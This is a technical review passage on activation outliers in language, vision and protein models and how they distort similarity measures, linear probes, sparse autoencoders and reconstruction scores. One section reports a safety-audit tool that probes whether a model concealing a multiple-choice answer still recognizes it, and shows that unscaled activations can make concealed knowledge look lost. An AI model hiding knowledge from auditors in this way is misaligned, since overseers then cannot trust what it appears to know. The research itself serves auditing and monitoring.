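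In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, has no such dominant coordinate. Euclidean distance was just as sensitive to a few coordinates as cosine similarity.

Position in the text explains part of the pattern. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

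To find out whether the outliers were hiding useful information, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by its average activation over 200 to 500 sentences and tried several corrections:

- Standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. It brought the scores closer to the human ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT.
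- Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary too much from token to token.
- Removing the mean and the seven directions of greatest variance generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.
- Replacing each value with its rank among the vector's coordinates helped in every layer, though often less than standardization.

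After standardization, the later layers of these models matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose general information about word meaning, but the information was still there and the similarity measure did not reflect it.

### The same problem in newer work

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) extends the result to nineteen text encoders, models that turn a whole text into one vector. Cosine similarity and rank-based measures perform differently on these vectors because of the dominant coordinates, as removing those coordinates showed.

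The problem also affects comparisons between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in a common direction, in twelve models. It ranged from 0.491 in a version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in Gemma 3 1B, where the maximum is 1. A raw cosine of 0.9 would therefore suggest strong resemblance in one model and very little in another.

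Researchers also use similarity scores to check whether two training runs of an SAE learn the same dictionary. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations from the middle of Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centers. Their average cosine similarity was 0.362 before subtracting the mean and 0.002 afterward. An SAE that keeps its dictionary directions close to the mean activation would therefore look stable across runs even if it had learned nothing useful.

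Subtracting the mean (centering) can also make a comparison worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested how well a model's representations of demographic groups matched survey data. Centering raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 across all pairs of groups. But the relevant comparisons were between groups of the same type, such as combinations of age and political party, and centering lowered the correlation by 0.036 to 0.080 within each of the three types tested. The overall gain came from comparisons between unlike groups, so a correction needs testing on the kind of comparison it will be used for.

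### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe has an advantage over cosine similarity because it gives each coordinate its own weight, which can be small or zero for an outlier.

A short calculation shows why standardization leaves the set of possible probes unchanged. Take any probe with weights w and constant b, and replace each activation x with its standardized version x′:

x′ᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

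Choosing w′ᵢ = σᵢwᵢ and b′ = b + w₁μ₁ + … + w_dμ_d gives exactly the same score for every input:

w′·x′ + b′ = w·x + b

The conversion also works in reverse, so every probe on standardized activations has an exact counterpart on raw ones. The same holds for any invertible matrix A, because if x′ = Ax, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw applied to x′ give the same score as w applied to x. An outlier's size alone therefore cannot make information linearly unreadable.

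The argument applies only to fixed, invertible transformations. It does not cover rounding to a few bits, which destroys information, or dividing each token's vector by its own length, because the length varies from token to token.

### Why training can still fail

The best possible probe may be the same before and after rescaling, but training may not find it. For a probe that starts with all weights at zero, the curvature of the loss along weight i is

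curvature = ¼ · average of xᵢ²

Gradient descent becomes unstable if its learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. How fast each other weight converges depends on its own curvature, which is much smaller.

In the opening example, the outlier's curvature is ¼ × 300², or 22,500. If the other 20 units of length are spread over about 4,096 coordinates, each has a typical size of 0.31 and a curvature of about 0.024, roughly 920,000 times smaller than the outlier's. With a learning rate of 1/22,500, gradient descent would need about 920,000 steps to move an ordinary weight 63% of the way to its best value. Standardization makes these curvatures equal, but correlated coordinates can still slow training. Whitening addresses this by also removing the correlations.

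The average of xᵢ² is the squared mean plus the variance. A coordinate that equals 300 at every token has zero variance, so it carries no information, but its large mean still limits the learning rate. Subtracting the mean is enough to remove that limit.

Better optimizers reduce the problem. L-BFGS, a common choice for small classifiers, estimates the curvature from its recent steps and adjusts for it. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes vision-language models with L-BFGS but still standardizes every coordinate. Its stated reason is that without this step, the size of the activations would dominate the optimizer's updates, and probe accuracy would reflect scale more than information.

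Penalties on large weights cause a separate problem that longer training cannot solve. Researchers add them to keep a probe from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and an L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values. A coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to influence the score, and both penalties discourage large weights. The table compares two coordinates that each move the score by 1 when they change by one standard deviation.

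| Standard deviation | Weight needed | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.0011 | 0.033 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 3.3 |

For the smaller coordinate to have the same influence, the L2 penalty must be 10,000 times as large, and the L1 penalty 100 times as large. A strong penalty can therefore lead a probe to use an outlier that predicts the label poorly and neglect ordinary coordinates that predict it well. In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, such a probe might rely on punctuation or position.

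Dividing by the standard deviation removes this bias. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the penalty's effect if the constant b is unpenalized, because b can absorb the shift. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) trains probes this way at 270 places in each model. It standardizes with statistics from the training data only and applies an L2 penalty to the weights but not to the constant.

According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, most earlier studies trained their probes on raw activations without standardizing them. Their positive results are still valid, since a probe that works has evidently found the information. But their failures are harder to interpret, because poor training could produce the same result as missing information.

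### A test with and without outliers

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, ran an experiment that distinguishes between these two explanations. They compared two versions of a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, one with a learned gate on its attention output that suppresses outliers. The largest recorded activation was 17,536 in the ungated model, at the first token in layer 8, and 378 in the gated model.

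They trained a linear probe at every layer of both models to predict the next token from the current token's activation, using Wikipedia text in sequences of up to 128 tokens. They varied whether they standardized the activations, whether they included the first position, and how long they trained. The short schedule was one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, and the long one was up to five passes at 0.0001.

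| Probe training | Ungated model compared with the gated one |
|---|---|
| Raw activations, short schedule | Much worse in layers 8 to 28 |
| Standardized, short schedule | Somewhat worse in layers 8 to 17 |
| Standardized, short schedule, no first position | About equal |
| Standardized, long schedule | About equal, with or without the first position |

In layers 8 to 28, the probes on raw activations from the ungated model did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. A probe with all its weights at zero makes that guess, so these probes would have done better with no training. Unstable training could cause this, but missing information alone would not. In the later rows, rescaling the inputs recovered most of the information, so it was present in the raw activations.

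The experiment shows that outliers can ruin a probe under a fixed training budget. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because it covers only one pair of models and a task with a separate output for every token in the vocabulary. A safety monitor usually has to separate only two classes, and its builder can train until the loss stops falling, so outliers could do much less damage to it.

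### When the weights come from averages

Some probes, such as difference-of-means probes, don't use gradient descent. A difference-of-means probe averages the activations in each class and uses the difference between the two averages as its weights. This avoids slow training, but its weights can't shrink to offset a coordinate's large scale. Multiplying a coordinate by 100 also multiplies its weight by 100, so its contribution to the score grows by a factor of 10,000. If the coordinate is mostly noise, that noise can outweigh the contributions of all the other coordinates.

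*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in a tool for safety audits. The tool tests whether a model that answers a multiple-choice question wrongly internally recognizes the right answer. It takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the correct option to get a direction. On a new question, the tool treats the option that scores highest along this direction as the one the model recognizes as correct.

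On Gemma 3, the tool identified the concealed answer 38.9% of the time with raw activations and 73.5% with standardized ones, compared with 25% by chance. A logistic probe trained on the standardized activations gave similar results, so the scale of the coordinates mattered more than the choice of probe.

Auditors would use a low score as evidence that a model has really lost some dangerous knowledge, so a misleadingly low score could have serious consequences. Across the eight models Dingeto tested, the tool scored between 28% and 40% on questions the model could not answer. The raw result for Gemma 3 falls within that range, so an auditor could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But in a control where Gemma 3 was answering honestly, the raw readout also scored only 34%, which suggested that the measurement was at fault.

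### What standardization leaves behind

Standardizing adds no computation once a probe is in use. Its builder can convert the weights back with wᵢ = w′ᵢ / σᵢ and adjust the constant, so that the probe works directly on raw activations.

Standardization is less effective against massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens. Suppose a coordinate has a huge value M at one token out of n and stays near zero at the rest. Its standard deviation is about M/√n, so the standardized value at that token is about

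M / (M/√n) = √n

The standardized value does not depend on M. With one spike in every 128 tokens, it is about 11 whether the original was 500 or 17,000. That is far smaller than the original but still well outside the usual range of about −3 to 3, which may explain why Kim and colleagues' short schedule left a gap that disappeared when they dropped the first position.

The spike also inflates the standard deviation used to scale every other token. In the Llama 2 7B example, where one value of 2,557 among 4,096 tokens gives a standard deviation of about 40, an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.005. Any information the coordinate holds at ordinary tokens becomes harder to learn. Only a few coordinates have massive activations, so the loss of information may be small, but calculating the statistics without the affected tokens would avoid it.

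Dropping the first position removes the massive activations only if they occur there. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. Leaving out the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B it remained at 99.7%. A builder therefore has to find the affected tokens in each model, which matters especially for monitors that pool activations over a whole conversation.

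### Where outliers make little difference

Two recent studies corrected for outliers and found that some of their main results barely changed. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, rank models by how evenly their activations spread over different directions. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (K · (λ₁² + … + λ_K²))

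Each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variances are equal and 1/K if a single direction has all the variance, so one large outlier could determine the ratio. To test this, they capped values more than three standard deviations from the mean in the five coordinates with the highest variance. The ranking of their eight models stayed the same.

The test was mild because Chakraborty and colleagues ran it on centered activations from the last layer, where many models have already cancelled their massive activations. The largest coordinate there held only about 9% of the variance on average. Capping values at three standard deviations also has little effect on a coordinate that is large at most tokens. In the middle layers, nearly all the variance lay in one direction in every model, so the measure could not distinguish the models there. Delisle and Tan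 attribute the same kind of concentration to massive activations.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict how the average activation for each vocabulary item changes from layer to layer. They replace the model's attention with its average over a large body of text and score the prediction by cosine similarity after subtracting the mean. In a separate test, they fix the outlier coordinates at their average values in the text.

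| Model | Coordinates pinned | Last-layer similarity before | After pinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 of 768 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 of 2,304 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53 of 5,120 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 4,096 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 of 3,072 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Pinning modestly improved results in three models and slightly worsened them in the two Llama models. The scores were already centered, so the comparison does not measure the distortion that a constant outlier would cause in an uncentered cosine similarity.

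The outliers mattered much more when a prediction was poor to begin with. Adler and colleagues also tried cruder substitutes for attention in Qwen3 14B. Pinning raised the average similarity across layers from 0.11 to 0.62 for one of these, but only from 0.82 to 0.83 for the main method. They attribute the difference to normalization, which spreads an error in an outlier to all the other coordinates at the next layer. The main method's errors were small enough to avoid this, but those of some cruder substitutes were not.

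## Why do outliers leave many dictionary features dead?

An outlier can disable most of an SAE's dictionary before the first training step, because an SAE starts with random weights. An outlier harms a linear probe only once training begins if the probe's weights all start at zero, as they can. A feature is dead if it never activates on any input. If 70% of a 32,000-feature dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 features are left to represent concepts.

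Simon and colleagues trained SAEs of the same design on many models and found that the share of dead features varied widely. It was almost zero for GPT-2 but over 70% for AlphaFold3. Within ESM3, a protein model, it ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. They traced these differences to coordinates with a large, nearly constant mean.

### Always on or never on

A feature's pre-activation is the value the SAE computes for it before applying ReLU or TopK. The biases are zero at the start of training, so the pre-activation is w·x, where w holds the feature's encoder weights. Splitting the input x into the average activation μ and the deviation from it gives

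w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is the same for every input. Only w·(x − μ) depends on what the input contains.

Simon and colleagues give an example in which one coordinate is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate gets +10 from it on every input. The feature's weight vector has length 1, so the other coordinates together typically add or subtract only about 1. The pre-activation therefore stays near 10, and the feature is always active. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the pre-activation stays near −10 and the feature is never active. Only features with a weight very close to zero on the large coordinate can respond to the content of the input.

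A weight of 0.01 is ordinary. If the vector has 4,096 coordinates, the entries of a random w are typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size.

A feature is "dead by ReLU" if its pre-activation is negative on every input. In a TopK SAE, a feature can have positive pre-activations and still never rank among the k largest, because the same few features, those with the highest w·μ, fill the top places on every input. Simon and colleagues call the excluded features "dead by TopK".

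### Predicting the share of dead features

Simon and colleagues use γ, the ratio ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, to predict the share of dead features. For activations with d coordinates, the derivation is as follows:

1. Across features with random weights, the constant part w·μ follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d.
2. Across inputs, the varying part w·(x − μ) has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
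3. Over N inputs, the varying part reaches at most about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26.
4. A feature is dead by ReLU if its constant part is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because no input can then raise the total above zero.

The factor √d cancels, which leaves

share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK SAE, a feature has to reach the top k out of n instead of merely exceeding zero. When γ is large, the constant parts decide the ranking, so the level a feature must reach is nearly the same for every input. It lies t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above the average constant part, so

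share dead by TopK ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This second formula counts every feature that never reaches the top k, including those dead by ReLU. The table uses k = 64 and n = 8,192, which give t_k = 2.42.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Φ(−4.26), about 0% | Formula unreliable below about 3 |
| 5 | Φ(−0.85), about 20% | Φ(1.57), about 94% |
| 15 | Φ(−0.28), about 39% | Φ(2.14), about 98% |
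| Extremely large | 50% | 99.2% |

With 4,096 coordinates, the example above has a γ of about 16, close to the value for AlphaFold3. The predictions depend little on the number of inputs, since C rises only from 3.7 for 10,000 inputs to 4.8 for a million.

### Testing the prediction

Simon and colleagues varied γ in artificial data with a single outlier coordinate. The share of dead features rose with γ and closely followed the ReLU formula, whether they changed γ through the mean or through the variation. Because they controlled γ directly, this is good evidence that the offset causes the deaths.

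They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, image, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. Many of these combinations share a model, so they are not independent tests, but the relationship also held within model families.

The ReLU formula tends to predict too many dead features when activations have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. In one layer of ESM3, the varying part reached about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, which was enough to activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

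Simon and colleagues normalize each token's vector before measuring γ, because differences in vector length between tokens inflate ‖σ‖ and make γ look too small. These differences don't affect how a token's features rank, since multiplying its vector by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Without normalization, layers with higher γ in DINOv3-7B, an image model, tended to have fewer dead features, the reverse of the true pattern.

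### Why training is slow to repair the damage

An SAE subtracts a learned bias b from every input, so training could remove the offset by moving b to μ. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial data. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its weights receive no gradient. It can recover only if another part of the SAE changes.

Features that are dead only because they rank too low recover fairly quickly. Once the active features have learned to reconstruct the mean, their activations shrink and the dead features can enter the top k. At γ = 20, this recovery took about 200,000 steps, even with the bias frozen. Features with permanently negative pre-activations can recover only if the bias changes, and none of them recovered while it was frozen.

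The bias moves slowly toward μ when γ is high. At γ = 5 or less, it covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps. At γ = 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70% by then, and 75 to 90% of the features were still dead.

One reason is that a large input makes the weights learn faster but not the bias, an imbalance that also slows the training of probes. The active features therefore learn to reconstruct a large mean long before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights, the bias covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps. With the weights training as usual, it had covered 87% after a million steps.

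Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After equal training, 98% of features were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

### Why auxiliary losses are not enough

A common remedy for dead features is AuxK, an extra loss that trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. AuxK applies ReLU first, so a feature with a negative pre-activation still receives no gradient. Simon and colleagues also found that AuxK did not make the bias learn faster.

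AuxK helps by preventing new deaths. When the active features shrink, some fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, these losses offset about half of the recovery among features that had ranked too low. AuxK keeps most of the vulnerable features above zero at moderate γ, but it helps much less at γ = 30 and above, where most features dead by ReLU have been so since the start.

In a middle layer of ESM3 with a γ of about 8, AuxK reduced the share of dead features at the end of training from 75% to 25%. In the worst models, at least 75% of features were still dead even with AuxK.

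### Subtracting the mean

Starting the bias at μ removes the constant part w·μ. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every activation (mean-centering), and it adds no computation when the SAE is in use. Before training, this initialization reduced the share of dead features from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3.

The extra features were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one ESM3 feature that identified them with an F1 score above 0.7, which requires few false alarms and few misses.

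| Dictionary size | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size.

The mean can be a poor choice of center when a few tokens have extreme activations. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised the share of features that were dead before training from 55% to 89%. The extreme tokens had pulled the mean away from where most activations lie, so subtracting it gave ordinary tokens a new offset. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Extreme tokens affect it less than they affect the mean, which minimizes squared distances. With the geometric median as the center, none of the features in that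 layer were dead.

### Deaths that remain after centering

In Evo1, a genomic model, centering reduced the share of features that were dead before training only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Features that line up with those four directions have by far the largest pre-activations, so they fill the top k on nearly every input.

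Standardizing each coordinate reduced the share of dead features from 73% to 49%. Whitening, which gives every principal component equal variance, reduced it to zero. Whitening also eliminated the 21 to 26% of dead features that remained in early layers of four other models, including ESM3. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the variance is concentrated in the equivalent of less than about 2% of the available dimensions.

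Whitening also changes what the SAE learns, because it makes errors in low-variance directions count as much as errors in high-variance ones. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) presents this as an advantage because training no longer favours high-variance directions. But those directions may contain more of the structure researchers want to find.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports a milder form of the same problem in language models. The output of attention layers varies in fewer directions than the residual stream does, and SAEs trained on data with fewer effective dimensions have more dead features. The paper addresses this by initializing the features within the directions along which the data varies most, which leaves the data unchanged. This method was unsuitable for Evo1, where it worked only when Simon and colleagues confined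 the whole dictionary to one or two directions.

Features can also die during training for reasons unrelated to outliers. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) links dead features to instability in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Simon and colleagues found that a strong L1 penalty left about 80% of features dead in an image model, even though centering meant none were dead at the start.

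### A different fix for Bird-MAE

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports an independent case in which about 80% of the features in SAEs for Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong, were dead from the start of training. In a histogram of 300,000 activation vectors, one of the 1,024 coordinates, number 296, ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while most other values stayed between −10 and 10. The coordinate was normal when it entered the first block and jumped to about 2,200 after that block's feed-forward layer.

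The fix was to train the SAE on activations taken after the normalization step before each feed-forward layer. That step's learned gain for coordinate 296 is close to zero, which nearly removes the outlier. The fix depends on this gain. When Simon and colleagues only normalized each token's length in ESM3, about 20% of features were still dead, and the SAE found fewer concepts than one trained on the original activations.

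The Bird-MAE case supports the diagnosis, since a nearly constant coordinate again coincided with features that were dead from the start. The fix was to read activations after normalization, which nearly removes the coordinate's variation between inputs and yields a dictionary that describes the input to one layer instead of the residual stream. Centering would have kept that variation, but the case includes no comparison between the two.

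### What this means for language models

The effect is worst in protein, genomic and image models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tested, although some features were dead before training. But they tested only GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, none of which resembles a large current model.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven newer models with up to 35 billion parameters. Almost all the SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead features. The team used an auxiliary loss and discarded extremely large activations, which were most common at the first token and in two of the smaller models. Dead features are therefore avoidable in these models, but the result does not show how many there would have been without these two measures.

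Massive activations may still limit how much of a dictionary is in use. Delisle and Tan subtracted the ordinary mean before training each SAE. When they also removed the first principal component, the number of features in regular use rose from 5,098 to 7,638 out of 14,336 in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 9,795 to 11,996 out of 16,384 in Llama 3.1 8B. They counted only features active on more than about one token in 1,000, so some of the others may be rare rather than dead.

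## Can a sparse autoencoder score well and still miss the content?

An SAE can have few dead features and still describe the activations poorly. The usual check is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the SAE's squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − μ‖²

Here μ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVU of 0, and always outputting the mean gives 1. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses FVU as one of its two main measures of fidelity for Google's SAEs, but notes that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

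Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can make the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) nearly meaningless as a score. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, with four times as many features as coordinates and at most 64 active features per token. The first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in these layers, so FVU mostly measured how well an SAE reconstructed that single direction.

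### How one direction hides the error

The error vector x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole, and the variance splits in the same way. If V is the total variance and w₁ is PC1's share, PC1 has variance w₁V and all the other directions together have (1 − w₁)V, which Delisle and Tan call content variance. Each part has its own FVU, so

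error along PC1 = w₁V · FVU_PC1

error outside PC1 = (1 − w₁)V · FVU_content

Adding these and dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and it accounted for less than 0.3% of their total error. Dropping that term leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen2.5 7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99.888% of the variance, leaving 0.112% for content. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance and missed 0.037%. Nearly all of that error fell on the content, so they missed about 33% of the content variance (0.037/0.112). The reported score therefore understated the content error by a factor of about 890. Treating all of the error as content error was accurate to within 0.2% in every model measured.

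| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The total score can even rank SAEs in the wrong order. It makes the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B look 180 times worse than those for Qwen2.5 7B, although the Gemma SAEs miss a third less of the content.

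"Content" is a reasonable name for what lies outside PC1, at least for classifying text. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four tasks, such as recognizing the sentiment of a review. The probes averaged 86.2% accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B's full activations and 86.3% with PC1 removed. Probes that used PC1 alone reached 38.7%, little better than guessing.

### The most important features change between runs

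Researchers rarely inspect every feature in a dictionary. They often rank features by importance and study the highest-ranked ones, for example to trace how a model reaches an answer. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by ablation. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set that feature to zero, and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose.

They then checked whether the same features appeared when they trained the SAE again with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature in the other SAE.

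| Model | Whole dictionary shared | Top 50 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 38% |
| Pythia-70M | 47% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 92% |

In seven of the ten models, the features that matter most to the model were harder than average to find again in another run. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

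The pattern depends on PC1's share of the variance. It reverses in the two Gemma models, where that share is lowest. In Pythia-1.4B, only 8% of the top 50 recurred at layer 12, where PC1 had 93% of the variance in a separate experiment. At the final layer, PC1's share was 11%, and 96% of the top 50 recurred.

The Llama models fall in between, although PC1 is about as dominant in Llama 3.1 8B as in GPT-2. Delisle and Tan attribute this to Llama's massive activations, which occur mainly at the beginning-of-sequence token. The features that reconstruct PC1 are active almost only at that token, so they account for less of the total importance.

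The reversal also occurs only at the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, and the 300 most important features recurred more often than average in all nine models with figures.

Part of the effect comes from setting features to zero, which can be an unnatural change. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another active value of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. The figure was only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of test explains most of the problem in GPT-2 but not in the other two models.

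### Many ways to build the same direction

Delisle and Tan's explanation is that an SAE can reconstruct PC1 exactly in infinitely many ways. Suppose a token's activation is 1,000 along PC1 and zero elsewhere. A single feature that points along PC1 could reproduce it with an activation of 1,000. Two features that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with PC1 could do so as well, with activations of about 1,667:

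| Contribution | Along PC1 | Along a second direction, u |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 500 | 1,590 |
| Feature B | 500 | −1,590 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 0 |

The direction u can be any direction at right angles to PC1. If another run uses a direction at right angles to both PC1 and u, its two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with A and B, below the threshold of 0.7. Both solutions are exact and fit within the limit of 64 active features. TopK training favors neither, so the outcome depends on the random seed.

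Removing feature A takes away 500 along PC1, but it also leaves B's −1,590 along u uncancelled. The model then receives a large value along u, where the original activation had none. A single feature can therefore look extremely important even though it is one arbitrary piece of a sum.

Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. They identified tiles by measuring each feature's alignment, the square of its cosine similarity with PC1. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at about the normal rate, while the tiles, which had intermediate alignments, recurred 0 to 2.6% of the time. A few features, found in only five of the ten dictionaries, had an alignment of at least 0.6 and recurred in every run. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features, and they accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportionate share of total importance.

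To test the role of cancellation, Delisle and Tan split each top feature's contribution into a PC1 part and a non-PC1 part. In Qwen2.5 7B, they removed one part of one feature at a time and added up the increases in loss over the top 50 features. The total was 0.28 for the PC1 parts and 5.07 for the non-PC1 parts. Removing all 50 PC1 parts at once instead raised the loss by 4.43, while removing all 50 non-PC1 parts raised it by only 1.98. This fits the cancellation explanation, because removing all the non-PC1 parts together leaves much less uncancelled.

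The proof covers only an activation that lies entirely along PC1. A trained SAE is more constrained, because its tiles must also fit with the rest of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan restarted only the PC1-aligned group of features from random weights, 40 times. After the same amount of further training, none of these attempts came within 1% of the original group's reconstruction error.

### Penalizing large activations

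The two-feature solution needs activations that add up to about 3,333, compared with 1,000 for the single aligned feature. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are. If the lack of a limit on size causes the instability, penalizing the sum of the activations should reduce it.

In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained content variance stayed at about 13.9%.

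With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features per SAE rose from about 65 to 1,307, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one aligned feature. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, down from 94%, and 72% of them recurred, up from 3%. The penalty seems to favour one particular way of sharing PC1 among many features.

In another experiment, Delisle and Tan targeted the tiles more directly by initializing one feature along PC1 and then training the SAE as usual. The median number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and sharing among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. However, reconstruction got worse, and the unexplained share of content variance rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

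The type of SAE matters for the same reason. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which discourages large activations, had top-50 sharing of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested. BatchTopK, which picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and a version of JumpReLU both showed the reversal in models where PC1 dominated.

### Taking PC1 out of the SAE

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which they call bypass, handles PC1 separately:

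1. They subtract the mean μ from the training activations and compute PC1 as a vector v₁ of length 1.
2. For each activation x, they calculate its PC1 coefficient, c = v₁·(x − μ).
3. They subtract cv₁ and train the SAE on what remains.
4. When the SAE is in use, they add cv₁ and μ back to its output before passing the result to the model.

The last step matters because the model's attention sinks depend on PC1. Replacing the PC1 coefficient with its average raised Qwen2.5 7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

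Post-hoc exclusion is a remedy that takes less compute and works on an existing SAE. It leaves the dictionary unchanged but removes from the importance ranking every feature with an alignment of at least 0.01, which was 0.7 to 3.9% of the live features. An excluded feature can still matter to the model, since *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that features active on many tokens serve functional roles.

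| Model | Top 50 shared, bypass | Top 50 shared, exclusion | Content error reduced by bypass | Splice cost reduced by bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.5% | 95% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
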